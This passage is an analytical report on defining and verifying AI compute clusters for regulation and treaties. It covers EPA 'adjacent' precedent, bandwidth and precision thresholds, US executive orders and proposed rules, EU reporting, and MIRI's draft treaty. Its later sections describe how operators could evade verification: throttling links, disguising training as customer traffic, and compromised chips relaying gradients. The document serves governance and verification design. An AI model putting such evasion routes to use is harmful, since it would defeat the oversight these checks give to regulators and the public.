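SpaceXAI also has a site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. A distance rule takes no account of the state line, which seems right for tracking, because fibre can cross it as easily as a road can. Regulators find the line harder to ignore. Mondaq's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation To States And Communities* reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and two environmental law groups sued the company in April 2026 over 57 gas turbines. They allege that the turbines powered Colossus 2 without the required air permits and added to health risks in both states. The dispute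 is about missing permits, not the site's boundary, but if a regulator treated sites on both sides of the line as one, the two states would have to agree on who was responsible.

### Fifty years of "adjacent"

Air-pollution law has dealt with the same boundary problem since the 1970s. The US Clean Air Act sets stricter permit requirements for a "major source", so a company may want to present one large plant as several small ones. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1980 rules, equipment belongs to one source if it is in the same broad industrial category, stands on "contiguous or adjacent" properties, and is under common control. The aim, which comes from a 1979 court decision, is to approximate the "common sense notion of a plant".

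The EPA considered adding a test of whether the activities functioned together, but rejected it because it feared the test would require endless detailed analysis. It also declined to set a distance. *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019) describes how officials began to use function anyway to decide what was adjacent. In 1981 they treated two General Motors operations a mile apart as one source because a dedicated railway and a shared production line connected them. Meta's fibre connects the parts of Prometheus in a similar way.

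In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected this approach in *Summit Petroleum*, a case about an oil and gas company, and held that "adjacent" refers only to physical proximity. The court's territory includes New Albany, Ohio, and Memphis, Tennessee.

For oil and gas, the EPA's *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas* (2016) counts separate sites under common control as one source only if they are within a quarter of a mile (400 metres) of each other and share equipment for processing or storage. The agency had first proposed to combine all such sites within that distance. Several states objected that they used a quarter of a mile only as an outer limit and judged each case within that limit.

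The 2016 rule also limits "daisy chaining", the EPA's term for linking distant sites through the sites between them, by requiring every site to be within a quarter of a mile of a hub. In the EPA's example, the hub is site A, which has storage tanks. A new well, B, is within a quarter of a mile of A and sends fluid to the tanks, so A and B are one source. Well C is within a quarter of a mile of B but not of A, so it stays separate, and it would stay separate even if it used A's tanks. Well D is within a quarter of a mile of A and uses the tanks, so it joins the source.

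If this rule were applied to the three AI sites with a 10 km limit, the result would depend on which site held the shared equipment, perhaps the main network switches. All three would form one system of 1.2 million H100e if B held it, but if A did, C would be excluded and the system would have 700,000. The rule gives a clear answer and cannot produce an endless chain of sites, but a tracker has to know what the sites share, and satellite images will rarely show the switches.

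State regulators and companies also disagreed about where to measure from. The regulators wanted the property line because it matters most for air quality outside the site. Companies preferred the centre of the equipment because wells often have no fence. The EPA chose the centre, which inspectors can locate more easily.

### Data centres under the same rule

The quarter-mile limit does not apply to data centres. For industries other than oil and gas, Idsal's memo directs EPA staff to consider only physical proximity, to allow for a gap such as a right of way, and to decide case by case without a fixed distance. States with their own approved programmes may do otherwise. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* refers developers to the memo, and *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, by the law firm Jackson Walker, confirms that it remains in effect.

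Virginia has gone further and suggested numbers for data centres. According to National Law Review's *What Data Center Developers Need to Know About Virginia DEQ's Recent Air* (2025), the state's environmental agency issued these benchmarks in January 2025, all measured between property boundaries:

| Gap between two data centres under common control | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.125 miles (200 m) | adjacent |
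| 0.125 to 0.25 miles | the agency decides case by case |
| 0.25 miles (400 m) or more | not adjacent |

The middle band is sensible for compute tracking because it shows in advance which cases need judgement, but its distances would not transfer well. Parts of Prometheus more than 400 metres apart would count as separate, even though Meta built a network to make them work together. An air permit also depends on who controls the generators, so a building that Meta rents from Vantage might count as Vantage's emissions source even if Meta owned every chip inside.

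Developers have already noticed that such rules reward careful placement. National Law Review advises them to consider Virginia's distances when choosing sites, and Jackson Walker says siting and ownership structures can determine whether a project needs only a minor permit or faces a process lasting years. Mondaq's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated Or Unchallenged* describes critics' threat in 2026 to sue over how permits grouped the power generation at a data centre in San Antonio.

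### Where the numbers come from

The EPA took its quarter-mile figure from state guidance rather than calculating it from how pollution behaves. It noted that the distance matched a common spacing between wells, since a square with quarter-mile sides covers 40 acres, a usual lease size. Commenters on the proposal had suggested distances from 44 feet to a mile.

For AI chips, 10 km has a slightly better technical justification, because it is the longest reach of the standard optical modules. But that reach is measured along the cable, not in a straight line on a map, and NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn covered 100 times the distance. An operator can do everything at 10.1 km that it can do at 9.9 km. Limits of 2 miles, 5 miles, 10 km and 50 km are all defensible on engineering grounds, so the choice between them has to be made on other grounds.

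Distance is still a reasonable stand-in for how easily an owner could connect two sites. Connecting nearby sites usually takes less cable and permission from fewer landowners and authorities. These requirements grow gradually with distance, so any limit is a convention, and a tracker should choose one that few pairs of sites fall close to. If every pair of a company's sites were either less than 6 km or more than 30 km apart, any limit between those distances would produce the same list. Publishing the distances between sites with the same owner would let readers check this and apply a different limit.

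A fixed distance chosen by convention is easier to defend in a database than in a law that companies have reason to avoid. Epoch AI's estimate of $290 million for 4,800 km of cable is about $60,000 per kilometre. At that rate, moving a planned site from 9 km away to 12 km would add around $180,000 for cable, plus the cost of any extra permits. By comparison, one of Vantage's buildings at Prometheus will cost about $2.4 billion with its chips, by Epoch AI's figures.

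## Can a cluster be defined by what it can do?

A company can avoid a 10 km limit by moving a planned site from 9 km away to 12 km away. The move makes no difference under the functional definition, because the company can still train one model across both sites. This makes the functional definition attractive for use in laws. But "able to train a large model together" can mean three different things, and the same chips can qualify under one meaning but not another.

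### Could, can or does

The hypothetical developer has four buildings of 100,000 H100e each: two on one campus, a third 8 km away and a fourth 900 km away. Suppose it has laid plenty of fibre between the first three, but only a 100 Gbit/s link reaches the fourth. It is currently training one model in the two campus buildings and serving customers from the other two.

| Test | The chips are one system if | Evidence needed | Who has the evidence | Largest system |
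|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | they could train a large model together after a network upgrade | number, type and location of the chips; cost and time of the upgrade | outsiders can estimate most of it | 400,000 H100e |
| Capability | they could do so now | network map, link capacities, software | the operator and its network suppliers | 300,000 H100e |
| Use | they are doing so | job records, traffic between sites | the developer, sometimes the cloud company | 200,000 H100e |

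Pilz and colleagues in effect applied the upgrade test within each campus. They accepted systems with a poor network, reasoning that an owner can replace it fairly cheaply. The test needs a limit on cost or time, because with enough money and a few years, a company could connect almost any two of its sites, and everything it owns would count as one cluster.

The best evidence of what a cluster can do now is a trial at the scale in question. NVIDIA's run between Chicago and Ashburn would not be enough to support a claim about 100,000 chips at each end. Without a trial, an auditor has to calculate the answer from a network map and data on how much of each link other traffic already uses.

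Use is easy to define, but it can change within a day. The developer's largest system would grow to 300,000 H100e when it added the third building to the run and disappear when the run ended. The records may also be split between companies. If OpenAI trained one model on Oracle's chips in Abilene and Microsoft's near Atlanta, neither Oracle nor Microsoft would have records of the whole run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists such splitting as a way to hide a large workload from a verifier.

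### What the test has to specify

A company can apply a capability test to its own chips only if the test contains numbers. One possible threshold is 10^20 operations per second, which the US Department of Commerce used in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024).

The proposed rule uses theoretical peak performance, as Pilz and colleagues do, though this measure can mislead. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak than NVIDIA's H100, but Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the MI300X is less useful for large-scale training because its software is weaker. Achieved performance would be closer to what the test is about, but it depends on which model the owner trains as a benchmark, and an owner who wants to stay below a threshold has no reason to run the benchmark well. Peak performance is safer for a rule because anyone with a list of the chips can calculate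 it.

The number format matters even more. If a rule leaves it open, two honest companies with identical halls of H100s could report figures that differ by a factor of two. Scher and colleagues offer a way around this, which is to multiply the speed by the number of bits. For an H100, in trillions of operations per second:

16-bit: 989 × 16 = 15,824

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The two results are almost the same, so it hardly matters which format a company uses to report an H100.

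A test also needs a time limit for the training. The proposed US rule would have made companies report any training run above 10^26 operations. Running at half its peak speed, about the rate in NVIDIA's test, a system at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would finish a run of that size in 23 days. A hall with 4 × 10^19 is far below the threshold but would need 58 days, which is still practical. To include every system that could finish the run in 90 days, the threshold would have to be about 2.6 × 10^19.

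Finally, the bar can be fixed or move with the frontier. In 8-bit terms, 10^20 operations per second was a quarter of Colossus's capacity in March 2025, but by late 2026 it was about 3% of Colossus 2's, by Epoch AI's latest estimate. Pilz and colleagues' bar of 1% of the leading system rises with this growth, which helps in studying who is near the frontier. In a law it would be odd, because a company's duties would depend on what its competitors had built. It could also exempt chips that are just as capable of training a dangerous model as they were a year earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that better algorithms let smaller amounts of computing do more, so a bar based on danger might have to fall.

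### Four halls and three links

Connections need a threshold of their own. Suppose one company has four halls, A, B, C and D, each with a peak of 4 × 10^19 operations per second. An 800 Gbit/s link joins A and B, a 200 Gbit/s link joins B and C, and a 400 Gbit/s link joins C and D. Two halls count as connected if a link above the threshold joins them, directly or through other halls:

| Link threshold | Systems | Largest system |
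|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | A–B–C–D | 1.6 × 10^20 |
| 300 Gbit/s | A–B and C–D | 8 × 10^19 |
| 500 Gbit/s | A–B, C and D | 8 × 10^19 |

With a 100 Gbit/s threshold, A and D belong to one system although no cable connects them directly, and the company is well above the 10^20 reporting threshold. With 300 Gbit/s, the figure in the proposed US rule, the link between B and C no longer counts. The company then has two systems of 8 × 10^19 each and doesn't have to report either.

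The company could arrange this result on purpose. If B and C had a 400 Gbit/s link, setting the link's equipment to half speed would split the system in two, and an engineer could quickly reverse the setting. A rule could instead count the speed that the installed equipment can reach, but then inspectors would have to look at the equipment.

The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to each link or to their total. If two 200 Gbit/s cables connect B and C, neither is above 300 Gbit/s, but together they carry 400 Gbit/s. Under a per-link test, there would still be two systems of 8 × 10^19, while under a test of total bandwidth there would be one of 1.6 × 10^20. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses the total bandwidth between separate servers.

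The number format can override all of this. If the 4 × 10^19 is a 16-bit figure for H100s, each pair of halls has 1.6 × 10^20 in 8-bit arithmetic, so both pairs would be above the line whatever happened to the link between B and C.

Real halls also have more than one cable each. In a modern AI data centre, every GPU can have its own 800 Gbit/s connection, so a single link of that speed between two halls provides very little bandwidth. A rule has to define a "link" as either one machine's connection to the network or everything that runs between two places.

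### When a whole cloud becomes one system

A connectivity test with no distance limit can also group too many sites together. Suppose a cloud company has 50 sites on several continents, each with 5 × 10^18 operations per second (about 2,500 H100e), a twentieth of the 10^20 line. If the company's own network connects them in a chain of 400 Gbit/s links, a test with a 300 Gbit/s threshold would count all 50 as one AI supercomputer with 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second.

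Published capacities suggest that this could easily happen. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 Gbit/s as typical for one link at the edge of a data centre. One such link would fall below a 300 Gbit/s threshold, but four in parallel would exceed it if the test added them up. The paper also cites Google's Espresso network as an example of traffic processing at the terabit scale, more than three times the threshold. The transatlantic cable MAREA can carry about 200 Tbit/s, so a company that used 0.2% of it for one connection would join its American and European sites into one cluster under this threshold.

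The test requires the capacity between two particular sites among one company's AI sites, and none of these figures measures that. They suggest the error is likely but don't show how far it would spread.

A chain of fast links can also join the chips of two competitors, for example if each company has a 400 Gbit/s connection to the same internet exchange. The test therefore needs a condition about who controls the machines or what kind of network connects them. The proposed US rule covered only "data center networking", which may exclude long-distance links, although the text does not define the phrase.

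Adding a distance limit would solve the problem of the 50 sites, but it would bring back the loophole that the functional definition was supposed to close.

### Whether a link is fast enough to help

A more natural test is whether the link makes the owner's training faster. Suppose two equal sites train a model of 10^12 parameters, exchanging 16 Tbit in each direction after every 5-second step, with no overlap between computing and communication. Working together, they get more done than one site alone only if their chips are busy more than half the time. So the exchange must take less than 5 seconds:

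16 Tbit ÷ 5 s = 3.2 Tbit/s

The table compares the work that the two sites do together with what one would do alone. Its last column assumes low-communication training with an exchange every 100 steps:

| Link | Time per exchange | Exchange every step | Exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Gbit/s | 80 s | 0.12 times | 1.72 times |
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 s | 0.22 times | 1.85 times |
| 800 Gbit/s | 20 s | 0.40 times | 1.92 times |
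| 3,200 Gbit/s | 5 s | 1.00 times | 1.98 times |

If halls A and B exchange data at every step, they do less than half as much work together as A would alone. They still count as one system under a 300 Gbit/s threshold. At that speed, synchronous training across both halls is only as fast as training in A alone for a model of about 94 billion parameters, so the threshold is far too low for a model ten times as large.

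A 300 Gbit/s threshold is too high for low-communication training. The 200 Gbit/s link between B and C would be good enough, although the resulting model might be somewhat worse. Google also trained one model across four regions with Decoupled DiLoCo, and this threshold would have counted those regions as four separate systems.

No single bandwidth figure can therefore determine whether two sites can train a large model together. The rule also has to specify a model size and a training method, and someone has to revise the figure as methods improve. Comparing the two sites' joint output with the output of one site alone would hold up better, but it requires much more information than the speed of a cable.

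The comparison is also stricter when the added site is small. If one site has a tenth of the other's capacity, adding it helps only if the chips are busy more than 91% of the time. The exchange then has to take under half a second, which requires 32 Tbit/s of bandwidth. An owner with two such unequal sites would probably use the smaller site for something else.

### What regulators can demand

Pilz and colleagues object to the functional definition because public reports almost never describe networks. That objection is close to decisive for a public database, but regulators do not have to rely on public reports. The Defense Production Act allows the US president to require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, according to the notice in the Federal Register. The Department of Commerce relied on that authority for the proposed rule, and had already sent a mandatory survey in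 January 2024 to companies it had identified as AI developers. It expected at most 15 companies, all of them large technology companies, to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters. Engineers at these companies must already know how their chips are connected, because they could not run the clusters otherwise.

That is a good reply to the objection, but the authority to ask is not enough. The proposed rule would have given companies 30 days to answer questions about their training plans, security and safety tests. The executive order behind it also required the location and total computing power of each cluster. Neither list included a map of the network, so each company would have decided which of its machines were connected, and officials would have received only the result. Officials could have asked for more, because the list of topics was open-ended.

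The answers would also have been confidential, so outside researchers could not have checked them or used them to correct a public database. The problem is harder between countries, because a government cannot order a rival's companies to hand over network plans and would have little reason to believe any plans it got.

### Checking the connections

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give auditors better evidence than a company's word. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers how to get a reliable map of a cluster's network. Operators' management software already shows how a cluster is connected, so a cooperative company could share what it displays. But it is unclear whether the software could resist cheap tampering, and the tools vary by supplier. Network cards and switches could report their connections instead, but each has information only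 about its direct neighbours, so an auditor would have to assemble the map from thousands of reports.

Chips could also be built to restrict their own connections. With a "fixed set", the manufacturer or operator assembles chips into a pod with fast internal connections and very limited external ones. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip it communicates with and connects to no more than a permitted number, which a regulator can change. Either way, an auditor would know the maximum cluster size without mapping the cables.

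The weak point is that two clusters can share a model through very few devices. The paper warns that a handful of compromised chips could pass averaged gradients from one supposedly separate cluster to the other. Each site sends the same 16 Tbit per step however many chips it has, so four 800 Gbit/s connections would provide the 3.2 Tbit/s at which joint training breaks even. Someone would therefore have to tamper with only a few devices out of perhaps 100,000.

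*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes similar pods of, say, 128 existing chips. Inspectors would rely on special network equipment, physical inspections and cameras. The operator would not have to show anyone its code, because a pod without enough bandwidth to the outside cannot take part in a large synchronous run. The bandwidth limits might allow a pod to serve text to customers but not images or video. They are also less effective against training methods that need little communication between pods.

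A slow link is stronger evidence against joint training than a fast link is for it, because a fast link may carry backups or customer traffic. An auditor therefore also needs to know what the chips are doing. Large training runs have recognisable patterns, such as steady high load on many chips and regular exchanges between them. But an operator could make training look like answering customer requests by accepting, say, a 20% loss of speed. To counter this, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an inspector read the code once while measuring the chips' power draw, then check later that the power draw still matches.

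Auditors could also sample the data going into and out of AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes tamper-evident taps that would record random samples of this data. Tapping a chip's own connections to its memory or to neighbouring chips would be very difficult. Taps are more realistic on the connections between servers, which are slower, at around 100 gigabytes per second, and have more open specifications.

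Cankaya and colleagues would place their device where a data centre's network meets the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device intercepts all traffic in both directions. It rewrites the parts of each packet's header that someone could use to hide a message, and it evens out the timing for the same reason.
2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does.
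3. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. A passive optical splitter lets the operator confirm that nothing else reaches the verifier.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them against the work that the operator declared.

If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 random records would have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

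The design assumes that the traffic consists mainly of customers' requests to a language model and the replies. Training across sites would produce far more. If each site sent 16 Tbit every 5 seconds, the operator would have to store about 35 petabytes (35 million gigabytes) per day for each direction, for as long as the agreement required. An agreement could forbid such traffic or exempt it from full storage, but then the verifier would need another way to check it.

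The device could help show whether a site was training a model with another site. It would not observe traffic between halls within the site, and Cankaya and colleagues are working on additional taps for that. It also depends on inspectors making sure that no other cable leaves the site. They would have to choose a physical perimeter, such as a building's walls or a campus fence, before they could test what the chips can do together.

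## How have laws and draft agreements drawn the boundary?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both a physical perimeter and a test of the network inside it. Later American texts dropped one or both of these criteria, and under a draft treaty from 2025 either one is enough. Few of these texts have legal force today.

| Text | Where the machines are | How they are connected | Size | Status |
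|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | in a single data centre | over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | anywhere | over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | vetoed in September 2024 |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule (2024) | anywhere | over 300 Gbit/s | over 10^20 operations per second | apparently never finalised |
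| Executive Order 14141 (January 2025) | one or more structures in a fixed location | no condition | able to develop a near-frontier model | revoked in July 2025 |
| Federal permitting order (July 2025) | in one "facility" | no condition | over 100 MW of new load | apparently in force |
| EU energy reporting rules (2023–24) | in a structure or group of structures | no condition | 500 kW of IT power | in force |
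| Draft treaty (2025) | in one place, or | over 25 Gbit/s in total, or working together | over 16 H100e | a proposal by researchers |

### One data centre and one network

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, this applied to any cluster with "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter". The machines had to be connected, directly or through one another, by data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and the set needed a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

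A cluster had to meet every condition, so the order applied a functional test to machines in one place. But it did not define "datacenter", and at some sites the duty to report would depend on whether the word means a building or a campus. In March 2026 Amazon's 16 buildings at New Carlisle averaged 42,900 H100e each, or 8.5 × 10^19 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If the order had still applied and a data centre was one building, Amazon might have had nothing to report, although the campus had nearly 14 times the threshold. An outsider could not have determined whether Amazon had to report under that reading, because the average building was only 15% below the threshold and Epoch AI's estimates are less accurate than that.

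The wording is also ambiguous about a cluster's extent. It covers a cluster that *has* a set of machines in one data centre, and such a cluster could include machines elsewhere. Suppose a company connects four data centres and only one of them passes the test. The company clearly has to report, but the order also requires the total computing power "available in each cluster", which could mean the power of one data centre or of all four.

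The location condition created a more serious gap in another part of the order, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Until the department defined those models, a model qualified only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the same conditions, including being in a single data centre. A foreign customer who split a run between two data centres could argue that the model did not qualify. NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn later showed that such a split can slow training by less than 4%.

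### Converting 10^20 into chips

The threshold of 10^20 operations per second looks precise, but the number of chips it represents depends on how a company counts. For H100s in the two usual training formats:

8-bit: 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips

16-bit: 10^20 ÷ (0.989 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000 chips

The order specified neither format. It also left open whether to use the doubled speeds that manufacturers quote for sparsity, and whether to count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation or two. AI chips do these two steps together and manufacturers count them as two, so counting them as one would halve every figure.

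| Way of counting | Speed of one H100, operations per second | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 |
| 16-bit, multiply-and-add counted once | 0.49 × 10^15 | 202,000 |

The order's number was therefore equivalent to anywhere from 25,300 to 202,000 H100s. The phrase "theoretical maximum" supports measuring speed in the fastest format, which for an H100 is 8-bit. But the order specified the maximum "for training AI", so a company that trained its models in 16-bit could argue that its 8-bit speed was irrelevant.

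Colossus 1 shows that this could have mattered in practice. In late summer 2024, it had about 100,000 H100e. Treated as H100s, those chips could perform 1.98 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit and 9.9 × 10^19 in 16-bit. Colossus 1, then one of the largest AI supercomputers in the world, was therefore either at about twice the reporting threshold or 1% below it, depending on which precision was counted.

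Newer chips make the fastest-format reading stricter. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit, so about 20,000 B200s reach 10^20. Its 4-bit mode is about twice as fast again. If developers can train in 4-bit, 10,000 B200s would be enough to meet the threshold, even if no one amends it.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed its own conditions in a new section 702.7 of its regulations. The Federal Register notice defines a cluster in two ways. In the questions for public comment, a cluster is a set of machines connected by "networking of over 300 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. In the proposed section itself, the connection must be "data center networking" of the same speed. Neither definition requires the machines to be in one place.

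The version in the questions seems to include any network, including the long-distance links that "data center networking" may exclude. The narrower phrase mattered because it was in section 702.7, which a company would have had to comply with.

The proposal also settled two of the open questions about counting by requiring companies to leave out sparsity and count a multiply-and-add as two operations. That removes the top and bottom rows of the table above. The proposal left open the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit, which changes the count by a factor of two.

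The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) described the new network condition as a higher threshold than the order's. The required speed is higher, but the definition could also cover far more machines because it drops the location condition. The department gave no reason for either change. It may have chosen the new speed because servers with NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100, typically had a 200 Gbit/s network connection for each GPU, while H100 servers had 400 Gbit/s. A threshold of 300 Gbit/s separates the two generations if it applies to each connection rather than to a whole server.

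The hypothetical developer with four buildings shows the effect of these choices. Assume that each building holds 100,000 H100s, that fast data-centre networking joins the two on one campus and the one 8 km away, and that only a 100 Gbit/s link reaches the one 900 km away. The developer would have to report:

| Definition | Counting in 8-bit | Counting in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, if a data centre is one building | 4 clusters, 400,000 chips | nothing |
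| Order 14110, if a data centre is one campus | 3 clusters, 400,000 chips | 1 cluster, 200,000 chips |
| Proposed section 702.7 | 2 clusters, 400,000 chips | 1 cluster, 300,000 chips |

At 8-bit precision, each building exceeds the threshold by itself, so the boundary affects only how many clusters the developer lists. At 16-bit precision, each building falls just below the threshold, so the boundary determines whether the developer reports 300,000 chips to the government or none. The number format and the boundary are separate issues, but if a rule is vague about one, the other matters much more.

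### Who would have reported, and when

Section 702.7 applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. At Abilene, that would clearly have included Oracle, which owns the chips. It might also have included Crusoe, which builds the campus, in which case the government would have received two reports on the same machines. OpenAI only uses the chips, so it would have reported its training runs but perhaps not the cluster.

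The rule covered American companies' foreign branches as well as anyone located in the United States. Without a location condition, an American company's cluster could include machines in several countries. A company could also create a reportable cluster without buying any chips. If it laid a fast cable between two of its sites, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, it would have "developed" a cluster of 1.2 × 10^20.

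Companies would have notified the department every quarter of their activities and of their plans for the next six months. The advance notice is useful because building a data centre takes longer than connecting two that already exist. Mayer Brown put the maximum penalty for ignoring the rule at a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine would matter little to a company with more than a billion dollars' worth of chips, but the prison term might deter its executives.

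Three business associations commented on the proposal, and none objected to the 300 Gbit/s threshold or the lack of a location condition. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, the software association SIIA (2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) were mainly worried about the work of quarterly reporting. All three also asked what would happen after a company had reported a cluster that kept running. The notice partly covered this case by allowing a company with nothing new to add to send a short confirmation, and to stop after seven in a row.

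CCIA and SIIA both wanted a consistent way to measure computing, and both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. SIIA described the principles as a way to calculate the computing used to make a model. Such a method helps with the threshold for training runs, but it doesn't specify which number format a company should use for the peak speed of its chips.

The boundary may have been unclear even though the associations did not raise it. Companies well above the threshold in any format had little to gain from arguing about the definition, and those that could stay below it by choosing a convenient reading had a reason not to ask for clarification.

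The proposal lost part of its legal basis within months. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as not yet enacted in November 2024. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. A further order, in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review all regulations and other actions taken under Order 14110. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which the revocation did not affect, so a later administration could revive the idea without a new statute.

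### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, kept the order's thresholds of 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second but dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. The bill is best known for its duties on developers of large models, but it also covered companies that operate computing clusters. It required them to identify any customer using enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, assess what the customer intended to do, and be able to shut down the customer's use of the cluster.

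This makes the boundary less important than in a reporting rule. The definition decides which cloud companies have duties, but those duties depend on how much computing a customer uses. A large cloud company would have gained little by arguing that two of its sites were separate clusters if either site alone exceeded the threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which regulates the developers of large models and puts no comparable duties on cluster operators.

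### Definitions for companies that want to be included

Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed six days before leaving office, comes closer to the functional definition than any other American text. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defines a "frontier AI data center" as one that could be used to develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. Models can be compared by their performance or by the computing used to develop them.

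The functional test applies to a data centre, which the order defines by place. A data centre is a facility with one or more "permanent or semi-permanent structures", or a dedicated space within one, and it operates in a fixed location. Both a single rented hall and a campus with 18 buildings qualify. Meta's tents at Prometheus probably count as semi-permanent structures, but the order does not explain how to decide whether sites spread along several kilometres of a business park are in one fixed location.

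The order also does not define a reasonable time. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 30% of peak 8-bit speed, one Abilene building of 127,000 H100e would need 77 days for the same training, and an average building at New Carlisle in March 2026, with about 43,000 H100e, would need more than seven months. By industry standards, 77 days is clearly reasonable, but more than seven months is debatable, particularly because the state of the art would advance in the meantime.

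The phrase "capable of being used" is also unclear when sites work together. A data centre too small to train a leading model alone could still supply a tenth of the chips for a training run across several campuses. It would then be "capable of being used" to develop that model, though only in combination with the other sites. Under that reading, the definition would include almost any AI data centre with a good enough connection, which would make the word "frontier" meaningless.

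This vagueness did little harm here, though it would be a serious flaw in a reporting rule. The order asked the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. Companies therefore wanted to meet the definition and had no reason to split a project in two to fall outside it. Officials would also choose among the applicants anyway.

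President Trump revoked Order 14141 in July 2025, when he signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that requires more than 100 MW of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data generation. It sets no condition about chips, networks or the ability to train a model, so a site that only runs inference qualifies if its new load is large enough.

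"Load" usually means the electricity a whole facility draws, including cooling. At Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 watts of total power per watt of IT power, 100 MW of load leaves 71 MW for IT equipment, enough for about 88,000 H100e at Abilene's efficiency. That happens to be close to the old reporting threshold, falling between the numbers of H100s needed to reach it at 8-bit and 16-bit precision.

The order does not define "facility", so a company can benefit from drawing the boundary widely. An average building at New Carlisle has 58 MW of IT power, or about 81 MW of load by the same ratio, so Amazon would need to count two such buildings together to qualify. Under a reporting threshold, Amazon would instead gain by counting the buildings separately. A government that used the same definition for both purposes should expect companies to describe the same site as one project in the permit application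 and as several in the report.

The limit also counts only new megawatts, so a company that expands an existing site by 90 MW does not reach it, however large the site already is, while a new 110 MW site does. Officials have some room to correct for this when they award financial support. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the loans, grants and tax incentives are for "Qualifying Projects", which include data centres above 100 MW and other infrastructure that senior officials select.

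### Energy reporting in Europe

European energy law covers data centres whether or not they contain AI chips. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 defines a data centre as a structure or group of structures that houses computer systems and related equipment. Data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report their energy and water use, among other things.

The phrase "group of structures" allows an operator to report a campus as one data centre, but it sets no maximum distance between the structures and doesn't require them to be networked. This is less of a problem for AI sites because the threshold is low. At Abilene's ratio, 500 kW supports only about 600 H100e. To avoid reporting, the owner of a large AI campus would have to divide it into hundreds of pieces, each smaller than any real building on such a campus.

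The reports could help a tracker check an estimate of a site's power, but energy use alone does not show how many AI chips are inside or whether they work together. A bank's data centre and a small AI cluster can have the same entry.

### Sixteen chips in a draft treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has by far the lowest computing threshold. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. No government has adopted the agreement, and they accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

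If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the definition. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more than 16 H100e. Chips form a networked cluster if any one of three conditions holds:

1. They are physically co-located.
2. The total bandwidth between separate servers is above 25 Gbit/s.
3. They "are networked to perform workloads together".

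Executive Order 14110 counted chips together only if they shared a location *and* a fast network. MIRI's draft counts them together if they share a location, have a fast link, *or* work together. An owner therefore cannot avoid the definition by moving the chips apart if they still have a fast link, or by slowing the link if they still work together. The first condition concerns where the chips are, the second what they can do, and the third what they are doing.

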